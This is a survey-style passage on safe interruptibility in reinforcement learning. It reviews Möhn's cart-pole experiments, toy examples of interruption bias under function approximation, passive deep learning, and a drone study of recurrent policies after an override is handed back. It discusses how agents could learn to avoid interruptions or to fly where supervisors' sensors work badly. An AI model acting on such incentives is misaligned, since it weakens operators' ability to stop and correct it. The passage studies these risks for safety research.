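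The cart almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a table of action values is useless here. Möhn's learners instead calculated each action's value as a weighted sum of 256 fixed wave-like functions of the state (a third-order Fourier basis). These functions extend over the whole track, so an update after a push in one place also changes the estimates elsewhere.

Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* originally reported that Sarsa(λ) spent four to six times as many steps on the left when interrupted as when uninterrupted, and that Q-learning spent two to three times as many. He later marked the report as outdated because the conclusion did not appear to hold after a correction to the method.

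### Armstrong's objection to the first measure

Möhn counted the steps that the cart spent within one unit of the centre. Armstrong pointed out that this measure could make even a perfectly interruptible learner look as if interruptions had influenced it. Möhn, writing as rmoehn on the forum LessWrong, explained that an uninterrupted cart can cross the line at 1.0 and come back, which adds further steps to the count, while an interrupted cart never comes back.

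Suppose two carts with identical policies each spend 60 steps on the left and 40 on the right before crossing the line. The interrupted cart's count stops there, with 60% of its steps on the left. The other cart returns from the right and spends another 80 steps on the right and 20 on the left, so it spends 40% of its 200 steps on the left. The interrupted learner looks biased, although both carts behaved the same way until the interruption.

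Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI suggested that Möhn stop counting in both cases as soon as the cart crossed the line. With this change, it was no longer obvious that interruptions pushed the cart to the left. The table shows the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of steps on the right to steps on the left, so negative numbers mean more time on the left.

| Run | Sarsa(λ), uninterrupted | Sarsa(λ), interrupted | Q-learning, uninterrupted | Q-learning, interrupted |
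|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.75 | −2.86 | 0.19 | −1.58 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −2.05 | −0.17 | −1.14 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −1.82 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.26 | −1.07 | 0.70 |
| 5 | −1.37 | 0.29 | 0.68 | −0.71 |

The interrupted learner was further to the left in seven of the ten comparisons. If interruptions had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen in seven or more of them about 17% of the time. Some of the ratios are also based on little data. In run 1, the count for uninterrupted Q-learning covers about 18,000 steps, compared with 168,000 for interrupted Q-learning.

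### The revised experiments

Möhn, in *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, used ten times as much data. He trained each algorithm in each environment for at least 156 rounds. Every round started from scratch and lasted 200 episodes of at most 500 steps. He also began to break ties between equally valued actions at random. The earlier program had always picked the same action, which made the cart's movements lopsided. The cart's average position over all the counted steps was as follows, with 0 as the centre of the track:

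| Algorithm | Mean, uninterrupted | Mean, interrupted | Standard deviation, uninterrupted | Standard deviation, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.450 | 0.374 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.485 | 0.394 |

Interrupted carts stayed slightly further left and moved around less. The shifts of 0.06 and 0.09 units are less than a fifth of the standard deviation, and Möhn gives no margin of error for them. The distribution of positions for Q-learning also stayed fairly stable for six million steps and then began to change again. Möhn concluded that he was left with more questions than answers.

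Interruptions shifted Q-learning slightly more than Sarsa(λ), the opposite of what theory suggests. But this experiment could not have tested the theory, because its interruptions end the episode, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's replace the agent's action. After a push across the line, the agent gets no further reward, while balancing forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 at the discount factor Möhn used for Q-learning. Even with a perfect table and unlimited data, Q-learning would learn not to cross the line, just as the warehouse robot learned to stay out of the rain. Möhn suggested further research on interruptions that switch the agent to another policy.

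The comparison between the algorithms is also uneven. Möhn used a discount factor of 0.99 for Sarsa(λ) and set λ to 0.9 for both algorithms. Unless the program stops passing credit back at each exploratory move, this λ makes Q-learning depend partly on the actions that followed, much as multi-step returns did for Rainbow on the whisky grid.

Measuring position causes another difficulty. A cart earns as much for balancing its pole on the left as in the centre, so the reward does not determine where a successful learner ends up. This may be why the results varied so much between runs. It also means that a cart that always stayed on the left could satisfy the 2016 definition, which compares rewards, because it would lose none. Position is relevant only to the informal aim that interruptions should not affect preferences at all. To test the definition, an experimenter would need a task in which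 avoiding interruptions reduces reward, and would have to measure that loss after turning the interruptions off.

A study of this size can still detect a large and consistent effect in particular programs. Möhn's experiments also show how easily a plausible measure can create an apparent effect, but they do not establish whether off-policy learning with approximation is indifferent to interruption.

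### When training ends early

One of Möhn's rounds contained at most 100,000 steps, spread over a continuous range of states. Interruptions slow learning about the actions they replace. This does no lasting harm if training continues forever, but it matters if training stops early.

Suppose a warehouse robot stores its estimates in a table and has already learned that sorting boxes earns 0.6. Carrying a box in earns 1, but the robot's estimate for this starts at 0, and its learning rate is 0.1. After 40 uninterrupted attempts, the estimate is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.99. If an operator replaces 36 of the 40 attempts with another action, the robot updates this estimate only four times, to 0.34, so it prefers to sort boxes. Every update was correct, but the estimate needs nine completed attempts to pass 0.6.

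More training solves this problem as long as some attempts always go through, but it does not solve the problem caused by different states sharing an estimate.

### One estimate for two states

In this constructed example, an approximator cannot distinguish between two states, x and y. The action "go" gives a reward of 1 in x and 0 in y, while "stay" gives 0.4 in both. Choices do not affect later rewards. The learner visits both states equally often and estimates the value of "go" as the average reward from the times it executed that action.

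Without interruptions, half of these rewards are 1 and half are 0. The estimate is 0.5, so the learner chooses "go".

Now suppose that an operator replaces half of the "go" attempts in x with "stay". Out of every 200 attempts, 100 are in y and give a reward of 0. Of the 100 in x, only 50 are carried out, and each gives a reward of 1. The estimate for "go" falls to 50/150, or 1/3. The estimate for "stay" remains 0.4, so the learner prefers to stay. If the operator then leaves, the learner will receive 0.4 per visit when it could have received 0.5.

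The learner used Q-learning and, as Orseau and Armstrong's model requires, recorded the executed action each time. The recorded rewards are all correct, but the interruptions changed the mix of states in the average. If the operator replaces a share p of the attempts in x, the estimate is (1 − p)/(2 − p), which is below 0.4 whenever p exceeds 1/3. If the operator replaces half of the attempts in y, the estimate rises to 2/3. The estimate stays the same if the operator interrupts equally often in both states.

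A table with separate entries for x and y would hold the values 1 and 0 regardless of p. The learner would then go in x and stay in y, for an average of 0.7. This resembles the icy-road example in the discussion of pruning, where the car's sensors could not detect the ice. Here the sensors may detect the difference between x and y, but the approximator discards it.

*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that Q-learning with merged states can converge, but to the solution of a smaller problem in which the states of each group occur with particular probabilities. If an interruption is more common in some states of a group than in others, it changes these probabilities for the blocked action, and so changes the problem that Q-learning solves. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) notes that an algorithm can be sure of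 finding the optimal policy only if the merged states have exactly the same values. Otherwise, in some problems, no algorithm that uses the merged states can find that policy, and one can only limit the loss.

### Estimates that extend to other states

An approximator can have the same weakness even if it distinguishes every state. In another invented example, a learner visits positions 0, 1 and 2 equally often and picks its actions at random during training. The reward for "stay" is always 0.4. The learner's three estimates for "go" must lie on a straight line, and it chooses the line with the smallest average squared error over its data. An operator then blocks 90% of the "go" attempts in position 2.

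| Position | True reward for "go" | Estimate without interruptions | Estimate with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

With little data from position 2, the line mostly follows the other two points, and extending it to position 2 gives an estimate that is far too low. The learner now stays in position 2, although going would give a reward of 1. It also stays in position 1, where nobody intervened, and staying there happens to be right.

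A curve with three free parameters could pass through all three points. Its estimates would be correct whether the learner had ten attempts in position 2 or a thousand, because there would be no error to distribute among the states. Off-policy indifference is therefore possible with approximation if the approximator can represent the true values exactly and training finds them. In longer tasks, training may fail to converge even when the approximator can represent those values. Sutton and Barto warn that estimates can grow without limit when a learner combines approximation, off-policy data and updates that rely on its own estimates of later states.

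### A state in which someone always intervenes

In the Q-learning algorithm that Langlois and Everitt analysed, an action the agent never executes keeps its starting value. The loading dock example shows how this can distort preferences. As before, sorting boxes earns 0.5, unloading earns 1, waiting at the dock earns 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. But now an operator forces the robot to wait on every visit to the dock, whatever its policy.

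If the entry for "unload" starts at 0, going to the dock appears to be worth nothing, and the robot sorts boxes. If it starts at 2, going appears to be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, when the correct value is 0.9, and the robot keeps going to the dock even though it has to wait there every time. The robot prefers the dock whenever the starting value is above about 0.56, so its preference depends on a number the programmer may have picked without much thought.

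In a neural network, the estimate for "unload" would probably change from its starting value, but only because of updates for other states and actions. If the operator in the straight-line example blocked every attempt in position 2, the estimate there would settle at −1.

The interrupted cart had a similar gap in its data. Every episode ended at the line, so the learner never balanced the pole to the right of it. Its estimates for that part of the track came from the waves it had fitted to data from the rest.

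### Deep learners that do not choose their own data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much a deep off-policy learner depends on choosing its own actions. They trained pairs of networks on Atari games with Double DQN, a variant of DQN. In each pair, the active agent played the game, while the passive agent trained on the same batches of experience in the same order but played only for evaluation. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights.

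The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately, and this pattern held across 57 games. Both agents should have done about equally well if off-policy learning made the source of the data irrelevant. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

In another version, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original. The copy kept learning from games the original played. Although the data came from a policy identical to its initial policy, the copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

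They then looked for the cause. Q-learning updates use the network's own estimate of the next state, so errors could build on each other. When the passive agent used the active agent's estimates instead, it no longer overrated its actions relative to the active agent, but the performance gap shrank only a little. The variety of actions in the data made more difference. When the active agent explored more, the passive agent came closer to matching the active agent's performance. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the network's wrong extrapolation to actions that are rare in its data.

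One of their tests used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. This is a kind of override, but it had no substantial effect on the gap. They had expected this, because randomness in the game does not add new actions to the data. Interruptions that the agent records as executed actions could add some variety, but if the operator always brakes, the extra data covers only braking.

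The experiments cannot show how large the effect would be under interruption, because they did not include interruptions and an interrupted agent usually still chooses many of its own actions. They do suggest how interruptions could cause harm. An agent that overrates an action normally tries it, gets less reward than expected and lowers its estimate. An operator who blocks the action prevents this correction, so a false estimate can persist in the states where people intervene. Rainbow DQN's success on the off-switch grid shows that a neural network can still ignore interruptions in a simple problem.

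Researchers who train agents on fixed datasets often handle such errors by keeping the agent close to the actions in the data, or by deliberately lowering its estimates for rare actions. Neither method suits an agent that should ignore interruptions, because the actions that operators block become rare in the data and the agent would learn to avoid them. In the loading dock example, a low estimate for "unload" keeps the robot away from the dock.

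### Choosing what to replay

El Mhamdi and colleagues end *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by warning that a neural network may overfit the states into which interruptions push the agents. For example, if passengers often steer a car onto the hard shoulder, its network will train on many more views of the hard shoulder than it otherwise would. It may then fit those views closely and views of the open road less well.

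El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a remedy based on experience replay. Deep Q-learning agents usually store recent experience and train on random samples from it, which lets them use each step several times. The remedy is to sample more often from periods when nobody has interrupted the agents for a long time. The researchers think this is likely to solve the problem, and that using data more efficiently could also make up for the extra exploration that interruptible agents need. They did not test either idea.

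The proposal should help with the hard shoulder, since a car that has driven undisturbed for a while is back on the roads its own policy would choose. It would not help in the example with states x and y. If the two states occur in random order, the learner's current state doesn't depend on the time since the last interruption. The sample would still contain two "go" steps from y for each one from x, and the estimate would still be 1/3. To get 0.5, the learner would have to count every remaining "go" step from x twice, which requires a record of how likely an interruption was at each step. Weighting also can't recover data on an action that the operator always blocks.

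The replay rule must also depend only on earlier interruptions. If it favoured episodes without interruptions, it would tend towards the bias described in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, where deleting the interrupted episodes made the worse action look better. In that example, a rule based on the time since the last interruption would keep the step that leads into the interrupted state, because the interruption happens after that step.

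## A drone under temporary override: what happens when control is handed back

The earlier cases concern what an agent learns when people interrupt it. Interruptions can also cause trouble for an agent that has stopped learning, if it chooses its actions partly from a memory of recent events. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, Cranfield University, 2026) examines this problem in a drone that flies through traffic using a learned policy. A remote pilot or an onboard collision-avoidance system can temporarily take over the steering. The paper examines how well the policy flies after "handback", when it regains control.

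### A policy with a memory

In a Markov decision process, the agent observes the complete state, but a drone does not, because other aircraft may be out of sensor range and reports about them may arrive late or not at all. Researchers model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives only an observation, such as the distances to a few nearby aircraft. One observation may not be enough to choose a good action, so the agent also needs its past observations and actions. Ideally, it would use this history to calculate a belief state, which *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018) defines as a probability distribution over the possible states.

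Exact beliefs are usually too hard to compute. A recurrent policy instead uses a neural network with a memory, called the hidden state, which the network updates at every step:

zₜ = F(zₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the current observation, and the policy chooses its action based on zₜ. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts (2022) found that as recurrent networks learned Q-values, their hidden states became more correlated with beliefs about the parts of the state that mattered for the task.

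### Overrides that depend on the past

Conrad and colleagues extended Langlois and Everitt's MAMDP to partially observable problems. As in Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme, the override can depend on the history Hₜ and not only on the current state:

π̇ₜ(ā | Hₜ) = P_A(ā | πₜ, Hₜ)

where P_A is the function that modifies the policy and ā is the executed action. The history includes who was in control at each step. The supervisor and the policy may each know only part of the history. A pilot might see an aircraft that the drone's sensors miss, for example.

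The model also has a termination function, which gives the probability that the supervisor hands back control after a given number of steps. An override therefore continues until handback, whereas in the 2016 scheme a new random draw at every step determined whether the override applied. Conrad and colleagues set θ to 1 because they assume an override always takes effect once the drone is in service.

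During an override, the policy keeps proposing actions that the drone does not execute. Its memory also keeps updating, but on observations that result from manoeuvres it did not choose. When the policy regains control, it chooses its next actions based on this altered memory.

If the drone updated its belief exactly, the belief would in most cases still be correct after an override. The update requires only the executed action and the observation that followed, and it usually doesn't matter who chose the action. It does matter if the pilot acts on private information, because a sudden turn is then evidence of something the drone cannot see. But a trained network only approximates the update, and it learns mostly from flights steered by its own policy. It may therefore update its memory badly after manoeuvres that its policy would rarely choose, much as the approximators in the previous section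 gave poor estimates for actions that were rare in their data.

### The simulation

The simulated drone flies at 1.5 metres per second over a flat square with sides of 20 metres, and controls only how fast it turns. In the tests, ten other aircraft move at 0.5 metres per second, occasionally change direction at random, and do not try to avoid the drone.

Each step lasts a tenth of a second. The drone observes at most the three nearest aircraft within 8 metres, through reports that are noisy, often out of date and sometimes missing. It can observe its destination for five steps, then not for the next 40. It travels 6 metres in those 40 steps, so it has to remember where it is going. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and a collision loses 30. Smaller terms reward progress and penalise delay, abrupt steering and flying too close to other aircraft.

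Conrad and colleagues trained the recurrent policy with PPO for five million steps. The share of training flights with an override rose gradually from zero to half, so the policy had practice with handback. Each of these overrides lasted 5 to 20 steps. The policy reached the destination in more than 75% of flights at every stage of training, with up to ten other aircraft. A network without memory reached it in only about 10% of flights, even with three other aircraft.

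The researchers programmed several supervisors to represent different reasons for an override:

| Supervisor | How it steers | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | by simple rules, using the policy's own observations | an onboard safety system |
| Oracular | towards the destination, knowing where every aircraft is | a ground system with more information |
| Max-separation | away from the nearest aircraft, ignoring the destination | a cautious pilot |
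| Antagonistic | away from the destination and towards other aircraft, but short of an immediate collision | an attacker |
| Hold-heading | straight ahead | a lost radio link |

The policy encountered the first four during training, but not the hold-heading supervisor.

### Comparing pairs of flights

To measure the effect of an override, Conrad and colleagues simulated flights in pairs. Both flights in a pair had the same starting point, destination and random seed for the traffic, but only one had an override. In the main experiment, the override began at step 100 or 140 and lasted 10 or 20 steps. The drone travels 3 metres in 20 steps and can turn by up to 120 degrees.

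The researchers counted two kinds of harm. In a post-handback collision, the interrupted drone crashes after handback but its uninterrupted counterpart never crashes. In a lost success, the interrupted drone fails to reach its destination but its counterpart succeeds. They excluded pairs in which either drone crashed during the override or within 15 steps of handback, to avoid blaming the policy for a supervisor's mistakes. With the standard recurrent policy, 15% of pairs had a post-handback collision and 23% had a lost success.

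These figures overstate the net harm because they leave out flights that an override saves. Suppose 80% of flights succeed with or without an override, but whether a given flight succeeds with one is independent of whether it would succeed without one. Then 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs would count as lost successes, even though overrides had not changed the overall success rate. The measures are more useful for comparing policies or supervisors than for estimating the net harm from an override.

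The antagonistic supervisor caused the most lost successes, 25% after overrides of 10 steps and 30% after overrides of 20. The handcrafted and hold-heading supervisors caused 18–20% after 10 steps and 23% after 20. The oracular supervisor caused the fewest at both durations.

A separate test divided the override into segments:

| Overrides in one flight | Total steps under override | Lost successes |
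|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | 35% |

The length of the longest override mattered more than the total length of all overrides. Conrad and colleagues think this is because damage to the memory accumulates until the policy regains control. But a supervisor can also push the drone further off course in two continuous seconds than in four separate half-seconds, if the policy corrects its course in between. The rate of 48% is well above the 30% that the worst supervisor caused with a 20-step override in the main experiment, so absolute rates from the two tests are not comparable.

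### What happens to the memory

Conrad and colleagues used linear probes to study what the network's memory (its hidden state) contained. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a quantity, such as the distance to the nearest aircraft, from that memory. Perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. In uninterrupted flights, the probes scored 0.80–0.86 for the drone's position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft. They still scored 0.55–0.64 when predicting what these quantities had been three seconds earlier.

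After an override, the scores fell most for past quantities and for the policy's next action. They fell less for current quantities, probably because new observations helped restore that information. A probe can also fail because the memory stores the same information in a different form, but the scores were still mostly lower after the researchers corrected for this. The researchers caution that a linear probe may miss information that remains in the memory.

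Greater loss of information was associated with failure. The rate of lost successes was 39% in the quarter of flights with the smallest loss and 54% in the quarter with the largest. The association remained after the researchers accounted for how far off course the drone was at handback, its heading error and its distance from the nearest aircraft.

They then tried to separate the effect of memory from the effect of being in a different place. They replayed an uninterrupted flight up to the moment of handback and replaced the drone's memory with its memory from the interrupted flight. This raised the post-handback collision rate by 4.6%, although the drone's position and current observation had not changed.

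The transplant shows that the memory affects what the drone does next, but it doesn't show that the override damaged the memory. The transplanted memory came from a drone in a different place, so even an accurate memory could have misled the drone that received it. A better control would be a memory from an uninterrupted flight that had ended equally far away.

The effects of an override can persist for some time. When the researchers gave the interrupted and uninterrupted networks identical observations after handback, the difference between their memories shrank steadily, but it shrank much less when each drone continued its own flight. Conrad and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which an altered memory changes the steering, which changes the observations, which alter the memory again. Some of the remaining difference is harmless, since drones in different places should have different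 memories.

Simple remedies did not work. Clearing the drone's memory at handback increased collisions because it also erased information the drone needed. If the destination is erased, for example, the drone may have to wait up to four seconds to observe it again. Freezing or hiding the observations during an override did not reliably help either.

### Telling the network about the override

The standard policy's input includes the drone's recent turns but not who chose them. Conrad and colleagues designed three networks that also receive the action the policy proposed on the previous step and a flag that shows whether a supervisor replaced it. El Mhamdi and colleagues used a similar signal to let agents discard interrupted steps. Conrad and colleagues keep those steps, and the network can use the signal to interpret them.

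The three networks use the extra inputs in different ways:

- The dual-feature network processes them separately from the other observations, then combines both in one memory.
- The dual-memory network keeps one memory for its surroundings and another for overrides, and combines them only when it chooses an action.
- The gated network uses them to strengthen, weaken or shift parts of the observation before these enter its memory.

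All three did better after handback than the standard policy, and at least about as well in training:

| Test | Standard policy | New networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled overrides, post-handback collisions | 15% | 4–6% |
| Scheduled overrides, lost successes | 23% | 7–14% |
| Overrides triggered by nearby aircraft, with some randomness, lost successes | 47% | 24–38% |
| Overrides by a human operator, lost successes | 65% | 21–25% |

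With scheduled overrides, the best results were 74% fewer post-handback collisions and 69% fewer lost successes than with the standard policy.

In the tests with nearby aircraft, the max-separation supervisor could take over when another aircraft came within 2 metres, and handed back control once every other aircraft was at least 3 metres away. In a version without randomness, it always took over at 2 metres. In that version, the dual-feature network had 24% lost successes and the gated network 29%, but the dual-memory network had 47%, hardly better than the standard policy. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the dual-memory network uses information about the override too late to affect how it remembers its surroundings.

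The main comparison does not separate the effect of the network designs from the effect of the extra inputs. The dual-feature network, one of the two best, is also the closest to a standard network that receives those inputs. This suggests that the flag may account for much of the improvement.

The evidence has other limits. One operator flew all the human tests. Each network was tested on 40 flights, so the 65% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The main experiment used 500 pairs of flights per setting, which reduces the effect of chance differences between flights but not between training runs, and the researchers call for more training runs. The policy controlled only one simulated drone, which flew in two dimensions at constant speed. They recommend further tests with three-dimensional flight, realistic communication delays and several learning agents.

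### Avoiding interruptions and recovering from them

These experiments measure how well an agent performs after an interruption, but they could not show whether it learns to avoid interruptions. The training program set the time of each override at random before the flight began, so the drone could avoid it only by reaching its destination first. In the tests with nearby aircraft, the drone's behaviour could trigger an override, but the drone was no longer learning.

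The training method would probably not make the drone indifferent to being overridden. PPO updates the policy using each action's advantage, which estimates how much better things went than a critic network predicted. Conrad and colleagues set the advantage to zero on overridden steps, so that training neither reinforces nor discourages actions the drone did not execute. But the advantages of earlier actions still reflect rewards from the override, and the critic learns to predict returns that include overridden steps.

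If supervisors reacted to the drone's position during training and their manoeuvres reduced its reward, the drone could acquire an adversarial state incentive. It might usefully learn to keep its distance from other aircraft, but it could also learn to fly where the supervisors' sensors work badly.

Conversely, a drone could be indifferent to interruptions and still perform badly after one. For example, it might turn the wrong way when the pilot hands back control because its destination is no longer in its memory.

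The 2016 definition requires good performance from the moment interruptions stop. But the theorems for Q-learning assume that the agent observes the complete state, so it can look up the best action wherever the supervisor leaves it. They don't guarantee good performance for an agent that depends on a learned memory, or for a deployed drone whose policy no longer changes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both concerns in its definition of interruptibility, which requires that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. Redirecting an agent is useful only if it then performs the changed task well.

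Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, use "interruptible" only for this kind of adaptation. They tested six language models on 165 web tasks in which a user added, corrected or withdrew a requirement partway through. When the user added one requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the addition. The message contained information needed for the task, so the difference does not measure how much the interruption itself reduced performance. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user gave a new starting point. The agent left the old one in the route form and reported times for the wrong journey, a mistake an agent can make without any incentive to resist its user.
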